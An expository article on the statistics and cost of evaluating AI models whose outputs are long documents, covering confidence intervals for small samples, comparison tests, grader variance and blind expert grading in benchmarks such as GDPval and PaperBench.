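# Evaluating AI Systems on Long Documents When Only a Few Outputs Can Be Judged

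## Why large samples are out of reach when each output is a document

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do in some area by giving it a set of tasks and scoring its outputs. For most of the history of machine learning, those outputs were short (a label, a letter, a few sentences), and a computer could score thousands of them in minutes. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now also write market reports, research papers, mathematical proofs and whole books, each of which takes a qualified reader hours to judge.

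Evaluators have responded with other kinds of evidence. Some ask a few experts to grade documents without knowing who or what wrote them. Others write detailed marking schemes, have one model grade another, check a sample of the claims in a document, or publish a single striking output and describe it closely. The strength of this evidence depends on what the evaluator wants to claim about the model and on how far evaluation with large samples has stopped working.

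### The usual recipe

The older method is the benchmark. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes it as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting model builders do what they like with the training set, and having them compete on how their models rank on the test set.

MMLU is a well-known test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question is a task, meaning one assignment for the model, and each attempt at a task is a run. The evaluator makes one run per question, compares the answer with the key, and reports the share correct, p. With n independent questions, the standard error of p is √(p(1−p)/n). For a model that gets 70% right, this is about 0.4 percentage points. The 95% interval, the range of true values compatible with the result at that level of confidence, is roughly 69.2%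 to 70.8%. Another model that scores three points higher is almost certainly better at questions of this sort.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) recounts how researchers cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 well-chosen ones with an error of about 2%, although choosing them depends on already having many models' answers to the full set. Tests of longer work leave much less room for such cuts. According to the same article, tests in which a model works through many steps with tools can be shrunk by a factor of 2 to 3.5 at best before the ranking of models suffers, compared with 100 to 200 for short-answer tests.

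### What fails when the output is a document

The recipe depends on each task having one correct answer, which reports don't have. People who evaluate text knew this well before language models could write reports. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) reviews a series of summarisation contests that the US standards agency NIST started in 2001. People wrote reference summaries for the machines to match, but different writers produced markedly different summaries, and assessors disagreed about how much of one summary another covered. Mayfield and colleagues propose treating the list of what a report should contain as one person's opinion. The person who sets the task decides what belongs in the report and must also assess it, possibly months later. They also advise against penalising an accurate, properly cited sentence that the assessor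 had not thought of. This makes grading workable, but it ties the score to one person's view of the task.

Scoring long outputs also takes a lot of time. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI systems to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and found that an expert grader (a person qualified in the subject) needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt. The outputs were code rather than prose, but the difficulty is the same. The researchers graded against a rubric, a set of written criteria with points or levels, and left most of the grading to a model judge, a language model that scores or compares documents. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) finds that most benchmarks for long research reports also use model judges, because there is no agreed correct report to compare against.

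The error formula above also requires the questions to be roughly independent, so that the result on one tells you little about the result on the next. PaperBench has 8,316 separately graded criteria, but they come from only 20 papers, and criteria within a paper tend to pass or fail together. For example, a submission that lacks the script for rerunning its experiments scores zero on every criterion about execution or results. The headline score is also an average over papers, so one paper's 2,551 criteria count for as much as another's 94. Starace and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that, with so many criteria, the number of papers understates how much the benchmark tests. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information as the data. For estimating how a model would do on a new paper, it is much closer to 20 than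 to 8,316, unless the criteria within each paper are almost unrelated.

Finally, long documents rarely come with a grader who knows the right answer. An answer key for a multiple-choice test is nearly always right, while an expert's verdict on a research paper is a measurement with its own errors. Experts make mistakes even in mathematics, where claims are either true or false. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a Proofs and Prompts post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, reports a search for counterexamples in 656 papers that mathematicians had posted online before August 2026. The search found no problems in about 36% of the papers, and in about 6% a central claim needed reworking.

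So an evaluator of documents also has to evaluate the grading, including its agreement, reliability and validity. Agreement is how often graders reach the same verdict. Two graders who flipped coins would agree half the time, so researchers often report kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce. Reliability is how far a score would stay the same with other graders, tasks or runs. Validity is how far the score supports the conclusion drawn from it. For example, a count of the spelling mistakes in a novel would be very reliable, but it would be almost no help in judging whether the novel is good.

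Reliability is usually easier to get than validity. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score and away from the quality they set out to measure. The guidance recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This takes little work for short answers, but it is hard for books because people can judge only a few of them.

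### The cost of reading

Suppose an evaluator wants to use books as test items, the way MMLU uses questions, with a modest sample of 1,000 books and three graders for each. Reading a 90,000-word book at 250 words a minute takes 6 hours. Three graders therefore need 18 hours per book, or 18,000 hours for the full sample. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is nine person-years of uninterrupted reading, and a sample of 10,000 books would take ninety.

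The reading speed is reasonable. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that the average silent reading speed in English is 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. Reading the thousand books would take almost thirteen person-years at the slow end of that range and seven and a half at the fast end, so the exact speed matters little.

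These hours are also for reading only. Following up a reference, checking a calculation, or going back to an earlier chapter to see whether the plot is consistent would take more time.

### Writing, generating and judging

Reading is one of three costs, and they behave differently. If an evaluation has T tasks and r runs on each, then roughly

total cost = T × [w + r × (g + k × j)]

where w is the cost of writing a task and its rubric, g the cost of generating one document, k the number of graders and j the cost of one grader's time on one document. The evaluator pays w once. Everything in the inner bracket comes round again with each run and each new model. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) builds a whole testing tool on this asymmetry, with an expensive model to write the rubric once and cheap ones to apply it every time.

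PaperBench has published figures for rubric writing, model runs and grading. Each rubric took several full days of expert labour, spread over weeks, with one of the replicated paper's original authors involved. Each 12-hour run with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400. Grading a run took an expert tens of hours, or cost about $66 with a model judge. If an expert takes twenty hours per run and earns $50 an hour, grading by hand costs $1,000 per run, and grading two or three runs takes as much expert time as writing the rubric. Starace and colleagues conducted 646 runs. Grading them all by hand at that pace would have taken six and a half person-years.

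With human graders, then, judging dominates. With the $66 judge, generating the output costs six times as much as judging it. (With o1 itself as the judge, at about $830 per paper, judging is back in front.)

For ordinary prose, human judging costs much more relative to generation. A 90,000-word book is about 120,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* quotes $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, a rather expensive model, so generating the book once costs about $9. Rewriting the book twenty times would cost roughly $200. Paying three people $50 an hour to read it once, at six hours each, would cost $900, and that rate is probably too low.

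Generation becomes the larger expense mainly when the model has to do costly work along the way, such as training other models or using tools for days. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, mentions a project at the AI company Anthropic that spent about $20,000 having a model write one compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions.

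One important exception is a document that a machine can check completely, which is possible for a formal mathematical proof but not for a market report or a novel. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts with results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000 and report that 42% of the results came with a full proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. For these, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but can skip reading the proof line by line. The rest need ordinary checking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

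### Four kinds of claim

Whether a small sample is a problem depends on what the evaluator wants to say. There are four main possibilities:

- An existence claim is that a model can produce a document of a given quality at least once. Example: "This model can write a novel that a publisher would accept."
- A rate claim is that it does so in a stated share of attempts. Example: "In 60% of attempts, the model writes a market report that an analyst would send out unchanged."
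- A comparison claim is that one model does better than another, or better than a person. Example: "Model A writes better market reports than model B."
- An absence claim is that a model cannot do something, or does it very rarely. Example: "This model does not invent court cases when it writes legal briefs."

The OpenAI release supports some kinds of claims better than others. Any single correct proof establishes an existence claim. The release also gives a success rate of 9% (372 of about 4,000 problems), but this depends on what counts as success. Leech and colleagues relay OpenAI's figure that 63% of the 372 are full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. Both rates apply to the problems OpenAI happened to choose, and another collection might give very different ones. Comparing the model with a rival would require giving the rival the same problems under similar conditions. The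 lack of a result on the other 3,600 or so problems is poor evidence that the model can't solve them, since another attempt or a better prompt might succeed.

### Has the basis of evidence shifted?

In *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks*, a post about AI systems that do scientific research, Jain (2025) argues that the field could use samples of 10,000 or more because outputs were short and cheap. Now that a model can write a sixty-page proposal with no single right version, neither generating nor judging 10,000 of them is feasible, and developers of AI research systems often report results on between 3 and 20 samples. Jain calls this "a fundamental change in what counts as evidence for model capability".

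Considerable evidence suggests that many evaluators now judge only a few outputs when each one is a document. In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026), three people who use stock-market reports professionally judged three reports, and the paper attributes the small number to a lack of time and resources. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* relies on two research questions, and the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers served as graders. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the old approach of using short, text-only, easily graded problems obsolete and encourages evaluators to accept outputs that are hard to grade.

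Some evaluations still use larger samples. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 200 human-annotated research reports, written by four AI systems on 50 questions. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 long professional tasks with outcomes that an evaluator can verify. Epoch AI also wants to keep reasoning benchmarks, to find out why models fail at bigger jobs, and Kapoor and colleagues, probably the leading advocates of small-sample testing, present it as a complement to benchmarks. The post's explanation also puts too much weight on computing costs, because for text, as the book example suggests, the scarce resource is readers.

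A small sample does not become more informative because a larger one would be expensive. The more ambitious reading of the post, that a few judged outputs can now support conclusions that used to require thousands, therefore doesn't follow. Evaluators can instead change the claim they make. Kapoor and colleagues recommend small samples for finding the upper limit of what a model can do, which is an existence claim. They say small samples are no use for comparing the accuracy of models, since the same model may vary more from run to run than two models differ from each other.

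Jain hopes the new style of evaluation will assess things like trustworthiness and robustness. These are awkward examples, because a robust system is one that works nearly every time, and one successful run can't show how often a system works. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a customer-service test on which performance could drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the system had to succeed on all eight runs.

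## What a handful of graded documents can show statistically

Suppose a model writes ten market reports and an expert judges eight of them good enough to send out. The estimated success rate is 80%. The formula from the MMLU example gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/10), or about 13 percentage points. Extending 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% interval of 55% to 105%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. If the expert had approved all ten reports, the standard error would have been zero and the interval would have run from 100% to 100%, even though ten reports are too few to establish the rate exactly.

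### Why the usual interval fails

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results varies around its true value in roughly a bell-shaped curve. Ten pass-or-fail results are too few for the curve to fit well. The formula also estimates the error from the observed share of successes, which is the main source of inaccuracy near 0% or 100%. A model with a true success rate of 90% will score ten out of ten in about 35% of evaluations, and the formula will give an error of zero for each of them.

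Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss a model's true success rate by simulating evaluations in which they knew that rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets per rate at each of four sizes (N = 3, 10, 30 and 100), and counted how many intervals contained the true rate. Even at N = 100, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse.

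If every true success rate is equally likely, so is every number of successes from 0 to N, where N is the number of documents. With three documents, half of all evaluations therefore end in zero or three successes, where the interval has no width and misses the true rate. Across all outcomes, the interval contains the true rate just under half the time at N = 3 and about 77% of the time at N = 10.

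The bootstrap has the same problem. It draws thousands of new samples from the data, with replacement, and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of their averages. When all ten reports are good, every new sample also contains ten good reports, so the interval again has zero width. In the same simulations, bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate much less often than they should.

### Intervals that suit small counts

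The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps the normal curve but drops the shortcut. For each possible true rate θ, it uses the standard error that θ itself implies, √(θ(1−θ)/n), and it includes every θ that lies within z standard errors of the observed share p. Solving for θ gives

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For eight good reports out of ten, the interval runs from 49% to 94%. Ten reports therefore can't rule out a model that fails half the time, or one that fails only about one time in sixteen. The interval can't run past 0 or 1, and it keeps some width even when every report passes.

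The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which success rates the evaluator considers plausible before seeing any results. The simplest choice treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n documents, the updated distribution (the posterior) is

θ ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s)

and the 95% interval runs between its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. This is the Beta-Bernoulli model. Eight good reports out of ten give Beta(9, 3) and an interval of 48% to 94%, almost the same as Wilson's. The two have different meanings, though. If evaluators repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of their Wilson intervals would contain the true rate. The Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing it, provided one accepts the prior. In the simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, both methods came close to their stated level at all four sample sizes.

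A third option, the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate. It is wider as a result, running from 44% to 97% for the ten market reports. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious for general use, but the caution is useful when someone wants to claim that a failure is rare.

The hardest kind of claim to support with a handful of documents is that a model doesn't make a certain error, because even a perfect record is weak evidence. Suppose an expert checks ten legal briefs and finds no invented court cases. If the model invents cases in a share q of its briefs, the chance of ten clean briefs is (1 − q)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 26%, which is therefore the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate. A model that invents cases in a quarter of its briefs would pass this test only about 6%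 of the time, but one that does so in a tenth of them would pass about 35% of the time. The expert would need 59 clean briefs to lower the limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

These intervals account only for chance in which documents were sampled, not for grading mistakes or for the evaluator choosing tasks because they were easy to grade.

### Comparing two models on a few tasks

When comparing two models, it helps to give both the same tasks, so that a hard task affects both. Suppose graders prefer model A's report to model B's on all five of five tasks. The sign test measures how likely such a result would be if the models were equally good. Each task would then be a coin flip, so the chance of five wins for A is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme result of five wins for B, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

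In a two-sided sign test, five wins out of five for model A give a p-value of 0.0625. This is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and five tasks can't produce a smaller value however much better A is. Six wins out of six give 0.031. With ten tasks, nine wins to one gives 0.021, but eight to two gives only 0.11. Ties make the threshold harder to reach because the usual version of the test drops them. Four wins and a tie count as four wins out of four, which gives 0.125. An evaluator can legitimately halve these p-values only if they committed, before seeing the results, to testing only whether A is better.

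The sign test also ignores how much better each report was. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the score differences by size, so it gives more weight to large ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package called evalstats and tests dozens of statistical methods on simulated evaluations. With 20 to 100 items and continuous scores, the Wilcoxon test detected a real difference 54% of the time, compared with 44% for the sign test. With five tasks, it has no such advantage because the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625 for both tests.

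### More tasks or more graders?

When graders give scores instead of verdicts, the evaluator has to decide how to spread the grading. Suppose there are n tasks, r runs on each task and k graders for each document, with different graders every time. Then

variance of the mean score = task variance/n + run variance/(nr) + grader variance/(nrk)

Task variance measures how much the model's typical score differs from one task to another. Run variance measures how much its scores differ when it attempts the same task again, and grader variance measures how much graders' scores differ for the same document. The standard error of the mean score is the square root of the total.

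Suppose the three variances are 2, 1 and 1.5 on a ten-point scale, and the evaluator can obtain 30 gradings. Thirty tasks with one run and one grader each give a variance of (2 + 1 + 1.5)/30 = 0.15, and a standard error of 0.39. Ten tasks with one run and three graders each give 2/10 + 1/10 + 1.5/30 = 0.35, and a standard error of 0.59. The extra graders reduce only the last term. Even with an unlimited number of graders, ten tasks with one run each would leave a standard error of 0.55, because the sample would still contain only ten documents.

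In the 30-task design, only one person grades each document, so the evaluator can't calculate kappa or any other measure of agreement between graders. The evaluator also can't tell whether a score of 3 reflects a bad report or a harsh grader or, with one run per task, whether the task was hard or the attempt was unlucky. A compromise is to grade 20 documents and give ten of them to a second grader, which also takes 30 gradings and has a standard error of about 0.45.

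Thirty tasks also cost more to write than ten. With these variances, if a new task and its document cost more than four times as much as one grading, the money is better spent on a second grader for every document than on extra tasks. That could easily happen if each task needs a detailed rubric and the documents are short, but it is less likely for books.

### When the same people grade everything

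The formula above requires fresh graders for every document, but most evaluations of long documents use the same two or three experts throughout. Some experts are stricter than others, and a strict grader is strict about every document, so the variance due to strictness shrinks with more graders but not with more documents. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives error formulas that show this for model judges, and the same holds for people.

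Suppose the grader variance of 1.5 consists of 0.5 for strictness and 1 for everything else. If one person grades all 30 tasks, the standard error rises from 0.39 to 0.80. If the same three people all grade the same ten tasks, it is 0.71, so this design now has the smaller error of the two. Dividing the 30 tasks among the three people, ten each, gives the lowest standard error, 0.55.

An evaluator with a single grader won't notice the problem, because the grader's strictness doesn't affect the spread of the scores. The usual calculation would give a standard error of about 0.37, less than half the real figure.

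Graders' strictness counts as error if the claim is about what experts in general would think of the reports, but not if it is only about the opinion of these particular graders. It also largely cancels when the same people grade two models and the evaluator looks at the difference between the models' scores, unless a grader happens to favour one model's style. The worst arrangement is to give model A's reports to one expert and model B's to another, because the evaluator then can't tell a difference in strictness from a difference in quality.

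### Estimating the variances

The variances in the example are invented, but generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates such variances from data. In the first step, called a G-study, several graders score documents from several tasks, and the researcher splits the variation in the scores into its sources, such as tasks, graders and their combinations. In the second step, called a D-study, the researcher puts these estimates into formulas like the one above to predict how reliable other designs would be. Researchers usually summarize reliability with the generalizability coefficient, which is the variance due to real differences between the people or systems under test, divided by that variance plus the error variance. A coefficient of 1 means the scores rank the people or systems without error.

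*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied the method to 120 short texts by 30 American college students learning Chinese. Each student wrote two stories and replied to two emails. Two trained human raters and seven AI models scored every text from 0 to 6. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. The AI coefficient was lower because the AI raters disagreed more about which students had written the better texts, although the human raters differed more in strictness.

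By the same estimates, doubling the number of tasks would raise the human coefficient from 0.81 to about 0.87, while doubling the number of raters would raise it to about 0.84. Song and colleagues estimate that to reach 0.8, each student would need four tasks of each type with one human rater, or two of each type with two raters. Both designs take eight gradings per student, so in this case spreading the work over more tasks had no clear advantage. This is because the same rater reads everything a student writes, and any quirk in how that rater responds to the student carries over from task to task.

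Perhaps the most useful result for evaluators of AI systems is that two raters can agree closely about one piece of writing and still know little about the writer. The two human raters' scores for the same task correlated at 0.75 for stories and 0.85 for emails, but the coefficient for one task and one rater was only 0.57 for stories and 0.54 for emails. A student might have answered a different email much better or much worse. In the same way, if three experts agree that a market report is excellent, their agreement is strong evidence about that report but much weaker evidence about the model's next one.

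These figures shouldn't be carried over directly to long documents. The texts took students 15 minutes to write, the human estimates depend on two raters, and the AI raters, which ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. When there are only two or three models to compare, the standard error is a better summary than the coefficient, because the coefficient depends on how much models differ and two or three are too few to estimate that.

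The variances are also hard to estimate from a small study. In Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated data, three model judges scored 120 short texts five times with each of four prompts, for a total of 7,200 ratings. The estimated variance in strictness between the judges was 0.077, but even with that many ratings, its 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 4.1 because there were only three judges. An evaluation with three human graders will likewise give very little information about how strict a fourth would be.

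### How small is too small?

Researchers disagree about whether evaluators should stop reporting statistics below a certain sample size. Arawjo sets the limit at 15 items, and evalstats prints nothing for fewer. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a cutoff, even for the normal-approximation interval they criticise. They argue that the sample size at which that interval becomes safe depends on the situation and is hard to know in advance, so it is simpler to use a method that works at every size.

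The case for the limit of 15 is fairly weak. Arawjo writes that he needed a cutoff to keep the analysis manageable and based it only loosely on his simulations. He found that controlling false positives without missing real differences is hardest around 15 items. He also cites a separate finding that methods for correcting model judges perform poorly with very few human grades. However, his appendix recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results from 10 items upwards, so his own results give no reason to avoid reporting a single success rate for 10 or 12 documents.

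His warning against bootstrap intervals below 100 items is much better supported. With 15 pass-or-fail results, the basic bootstrap interval contained the true rate 69% of the time, against 96% for the Wilson interval. The simulations included many models that almost always pass or almost always fail, and the bootstrap is weakest in those cases. On samples from real benchmark results, its coverage was 86%, still below the Wilson interval's 96%. For scores on a five-point scale, bootstrap coverage was 92%, so using it for rubric scores is a smaller mistake.

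A sample can pass the limit and still be uninformative. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a student tries eight prompts for sorting customer-support messages and tests each on the same 20 messages. The prompt with the highest score is an inferior one 43% of the time. With properly calibrated intervals for all 28 pairs of prompts, the student could rule out even the worst prompt in only 3% of samples. With 80 messages, the student could rule it out in 97% of samples.

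On balance, a wide interval is more useful than none. An evaluator who can't report an interval for eight good reports out of ten will probably report just "80%", and readers will trust that figure too much. A minimum sample size makes more sense for software that runs many comparisons automatically, because the user may not notice that a sample was too small to show a difference.

### What the prior adds when there are five documents

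Bayesian methods give an answer at any sample size, though with no samples the answer is just the prior. Arawjo is sympathetic to them and uses one to compare scores on a five-point scale. He uses non-Bayesian methods elsewhere, partly because users find it hard to choose a prior and partly because many of his readers expect the more familiar results.

The choice of prior matters a lot when the sample is small. A Beta(a, b) prior works as if the evaluator had already seen a + b documents, of which a were good. After s good documents out of n, the estimated success rate is (a + s)/(a + b + n), and the prior's share of the weight is (a + b)/(a + b + n). For the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), this share is 2% with 100 documents and 29% with five. The table applies three priors to the same results.

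| Prior | Estimate after 5 good out of 5 | 95% interval after 5 out of 5 | Estimate after 95 good out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 86% | 54% to over 99% | 94% |
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 8) | 47% | 23% to 71% | 88% |
| Hopeful, Beta(8, 2) | 87% | 66% to 98% | 94% |

After five good documents out of five, the sceptic still thinks the model probably fails more often than it succeeds, because two-thirds of that estimate comes from the prior. After 95 good documents out of 100, all three evaluators agree that the model usually succeeds.

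The flat prior is a reasonable default, and its errors tend to be cautious. When Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated models whose true success rates clustered in a narrow range instead of spreading evenly, the intervals were too wide, but the problem faded quickly as the samples grew. A more specific prior can give narrower intervals, but only if it is right, and evaluators rarely have good grounds for one.

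Results from other models on the same tasks can help place a new model when only a few of its outputs have been graded. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions and used the results to place new models in the ranking. The six models divide the scale into seven intervals, and the method gives the probability that a new model falls in each. With 20 questions, the most likely interval had a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, it fell below 50%, and the new model could usually belong in several places. The method also depends on 3,000 earlier answers, which are easy to collect when a computer can mark them, but few evaluators will have 3,000 graded reports.

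The prior matters just as much for comparisons. With a flat prior on how often graders prefer model A, five wins out of five give a 98% probability that A is the better model. That sounds far more decisive than the p-value of 0.0625 from the same results, but it depends on the flat prior, under which A is as likely to win nearly every time as about half the time. If the evaluator expects the two models to be close and uses a Beta(10, 10) prior instead, the probability drops to 85%. An evaluator who reports a Bayesian result from five documents should therefore state the prior and give the result under at least one other.

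## Blind grading by human experts

When a document has no answer key, an evaluator can ask people who do the same kind of work professionally to judge it. In blind grading, an expert judges a document without knowing who or what wrote it. The expert may score the document or make a pairwise comparison, deciding which of two documents is better or calling a tie. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, is one of the largest evaluations of this kind and gives a good idea of what the method costs.

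### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,320 tasks from people in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, financial analysts and film editors. Each contributor had at least four years' experience and supplied a request based on their own work, any files needed, and a finished document. Reviewers checked each task five times on average. The human grading uses 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, which take an experienced professional about 7 hours on average. In one of them, shown on the paper's 2026 conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a procedure for handling reservations at its guest houses.

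The model attempts each task three times. Three experts from the relevant occupation then compare each of its documents with the human one. They see the request, the files and the unlabelled documents, then rank the documents and write down their reasons. This gives nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours, or a person-year.

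That estimate is probably low. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, and at that pace 1,980 comparisons would take 3,600 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues used median wages for each occupation to estimate that a first grading costs $86, or about $170,000 per model. The 220 human documents took roughly 1,500 hours to write, so grading one model would take longer than writing all the documents it is compared with.

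Nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks also give less precision than 1,980 comparisons on different tasks would. Suppose a model wins half its comparisons and two graders agree on a document 71% of the time, about the level of agreement in GDPval. With one run and one grader per task, the win rate would have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Three runs and three graders per task would reduce it to between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on how much the model's quality varies from run to run. Using a different task for each comparison would reduce it to 1.1 points, but the full set has only 1,320 tasks, so someone would have to write another 660.

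### What blinding hides

Graders who know that an AI system wrote a document may mark it down on principle or mark it up because they are impressed. Blinding should prevent both. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but did not edit the documents, and they acknowledge that experts may still have guessed which model wrote them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

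Removing these clues would mean editing the documents, so graders would no longer be judging what the model wrote. An easier safeguard is to ask graders, after they give their verdicts, which document they think came from a model. Many correct guesses wouldn't prove bias, since a grader may recognise the model's document by its mistakes. But the evaluator should suspect bias if graders who guessed correctly were much harder on the model than other graders of the same documents.

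Appearance can also sway graders who don't know where a document came from. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks but 46% when the output was a PDF and 48% when it was a PowerPoint file. Attractive layout may explain some of this gap. The plain-text tasks may also have been harder, because they came from different occupations.

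The graders' written reasons help show what the win rate measures. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped these reasons and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to inspect its own pages removed the squares and, together with a few other changes, including picking the best of four attempts, raised its win rate by about five points. The graders were right to object to the squares, but the win rate therefore partly reflects formatting faults, not only professional judgement.

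### Reading the scores

The scores in the 2025 paper are out of date. The best model in that paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human experts. The top model in the 2026 poster scored about 74%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 family.

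These figures count ties as successes, so a model can score 50% while losing more often than it wins. Two equally good writers who tie on 20% of tasks and split the rest evenly would each have a win rate of 40% and a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Epoch AI shows the plain win rate by default for this benchmark and offers the win-or-tie rate as an option. The choice matters less for recent models, because a model that loses only 15% of its comparisons wins more often than it loses unless at least 70% of them are ties.

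GDPval compares the model's output with one document by one professional, and the prompt spells out everything the model needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval therefore supports comparisons between models and professionals on well-specified tasks with no follow-up questions, which are only part of most office jobs.

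There is some evidence on whether the scores predict anything outside the test. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's economists, compared GDPval results with how businesses use the company's models. Departments where GPT-5.6 improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of frontier models faster. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

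### Comparisons or scores?

GDPval has experts choose the better of two documents instead of scoring each one. Differences in strictness between graders therefore largely cancel out, and graders don't have to decide whether a report deserves a 6 or a 7. The drawback is that the result depends on which model is used for comparison. A model could win 80% of its comparisons with another model even if no client would accept a report from either.

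A document can lose to the human version and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate the GPT-5 documents that had lost. In about 29% of the new ratings, the experts judged the document bad or catastrophic, and in 23% they judged it better than the human version. In the rest, nearly half, they judged it usable but weaker. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, but based on these ratings it may have produced a usable document more than 80% of the time.

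A claim about what fraction of reports are usable therefore needs an absolute verdict on each report, so the result again depends on how strict the grader is. Since most of the grader's work is reading, it makes sense to ask both which report is better and whether the grader would send out each one as it stands.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to allow ties. A forced choice makes graders with no preference pick at random, which lowers agreement. Allowing ties lets them report that they have no preference, but some graders will use a tie to avoid a hard decision. I would allow ties when the question is whether two models differ at all, since frequent ties are then some evidence that they don't.

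### How often experts agree

In GDPval, agreement between two experts who graded the same document averaged 71%. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and calculate agreement by subtracting the difference between the two graders' scores from 1. A tie and a win therefore count as half an agreement, so 71% is not the share of identical verdicts. On this measure, two graders who tossed coins to choose between win and loss would average 50%, and two who picked at random among win, tie and loss would average 56%.

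OpenAI also trained a model judge to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five points less than the experts agreed with each other. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the judge's improvement over chance was about three-quarters of the experts'. The judge is based on GPT-5, and it matched the experts less well on documents by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge couldn't grade them reliably, and they still recommend using human experts.

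A larger set of comparisons comes from Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They had AI systems write pairs of research reports on the same question and collected judgements on 5,651 pairs. Three graders, from a pool of 16 with at least a master's degree, judged each pair. The graders saw "Report 1" and "Report 2" in random order, with no information about the system behind them, and had to choose one. Two graders agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so

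kappa = (0.714 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.428

with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.44. Kappa was highest for law (0.50) and for science and technology (0.48), and lowest for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35).

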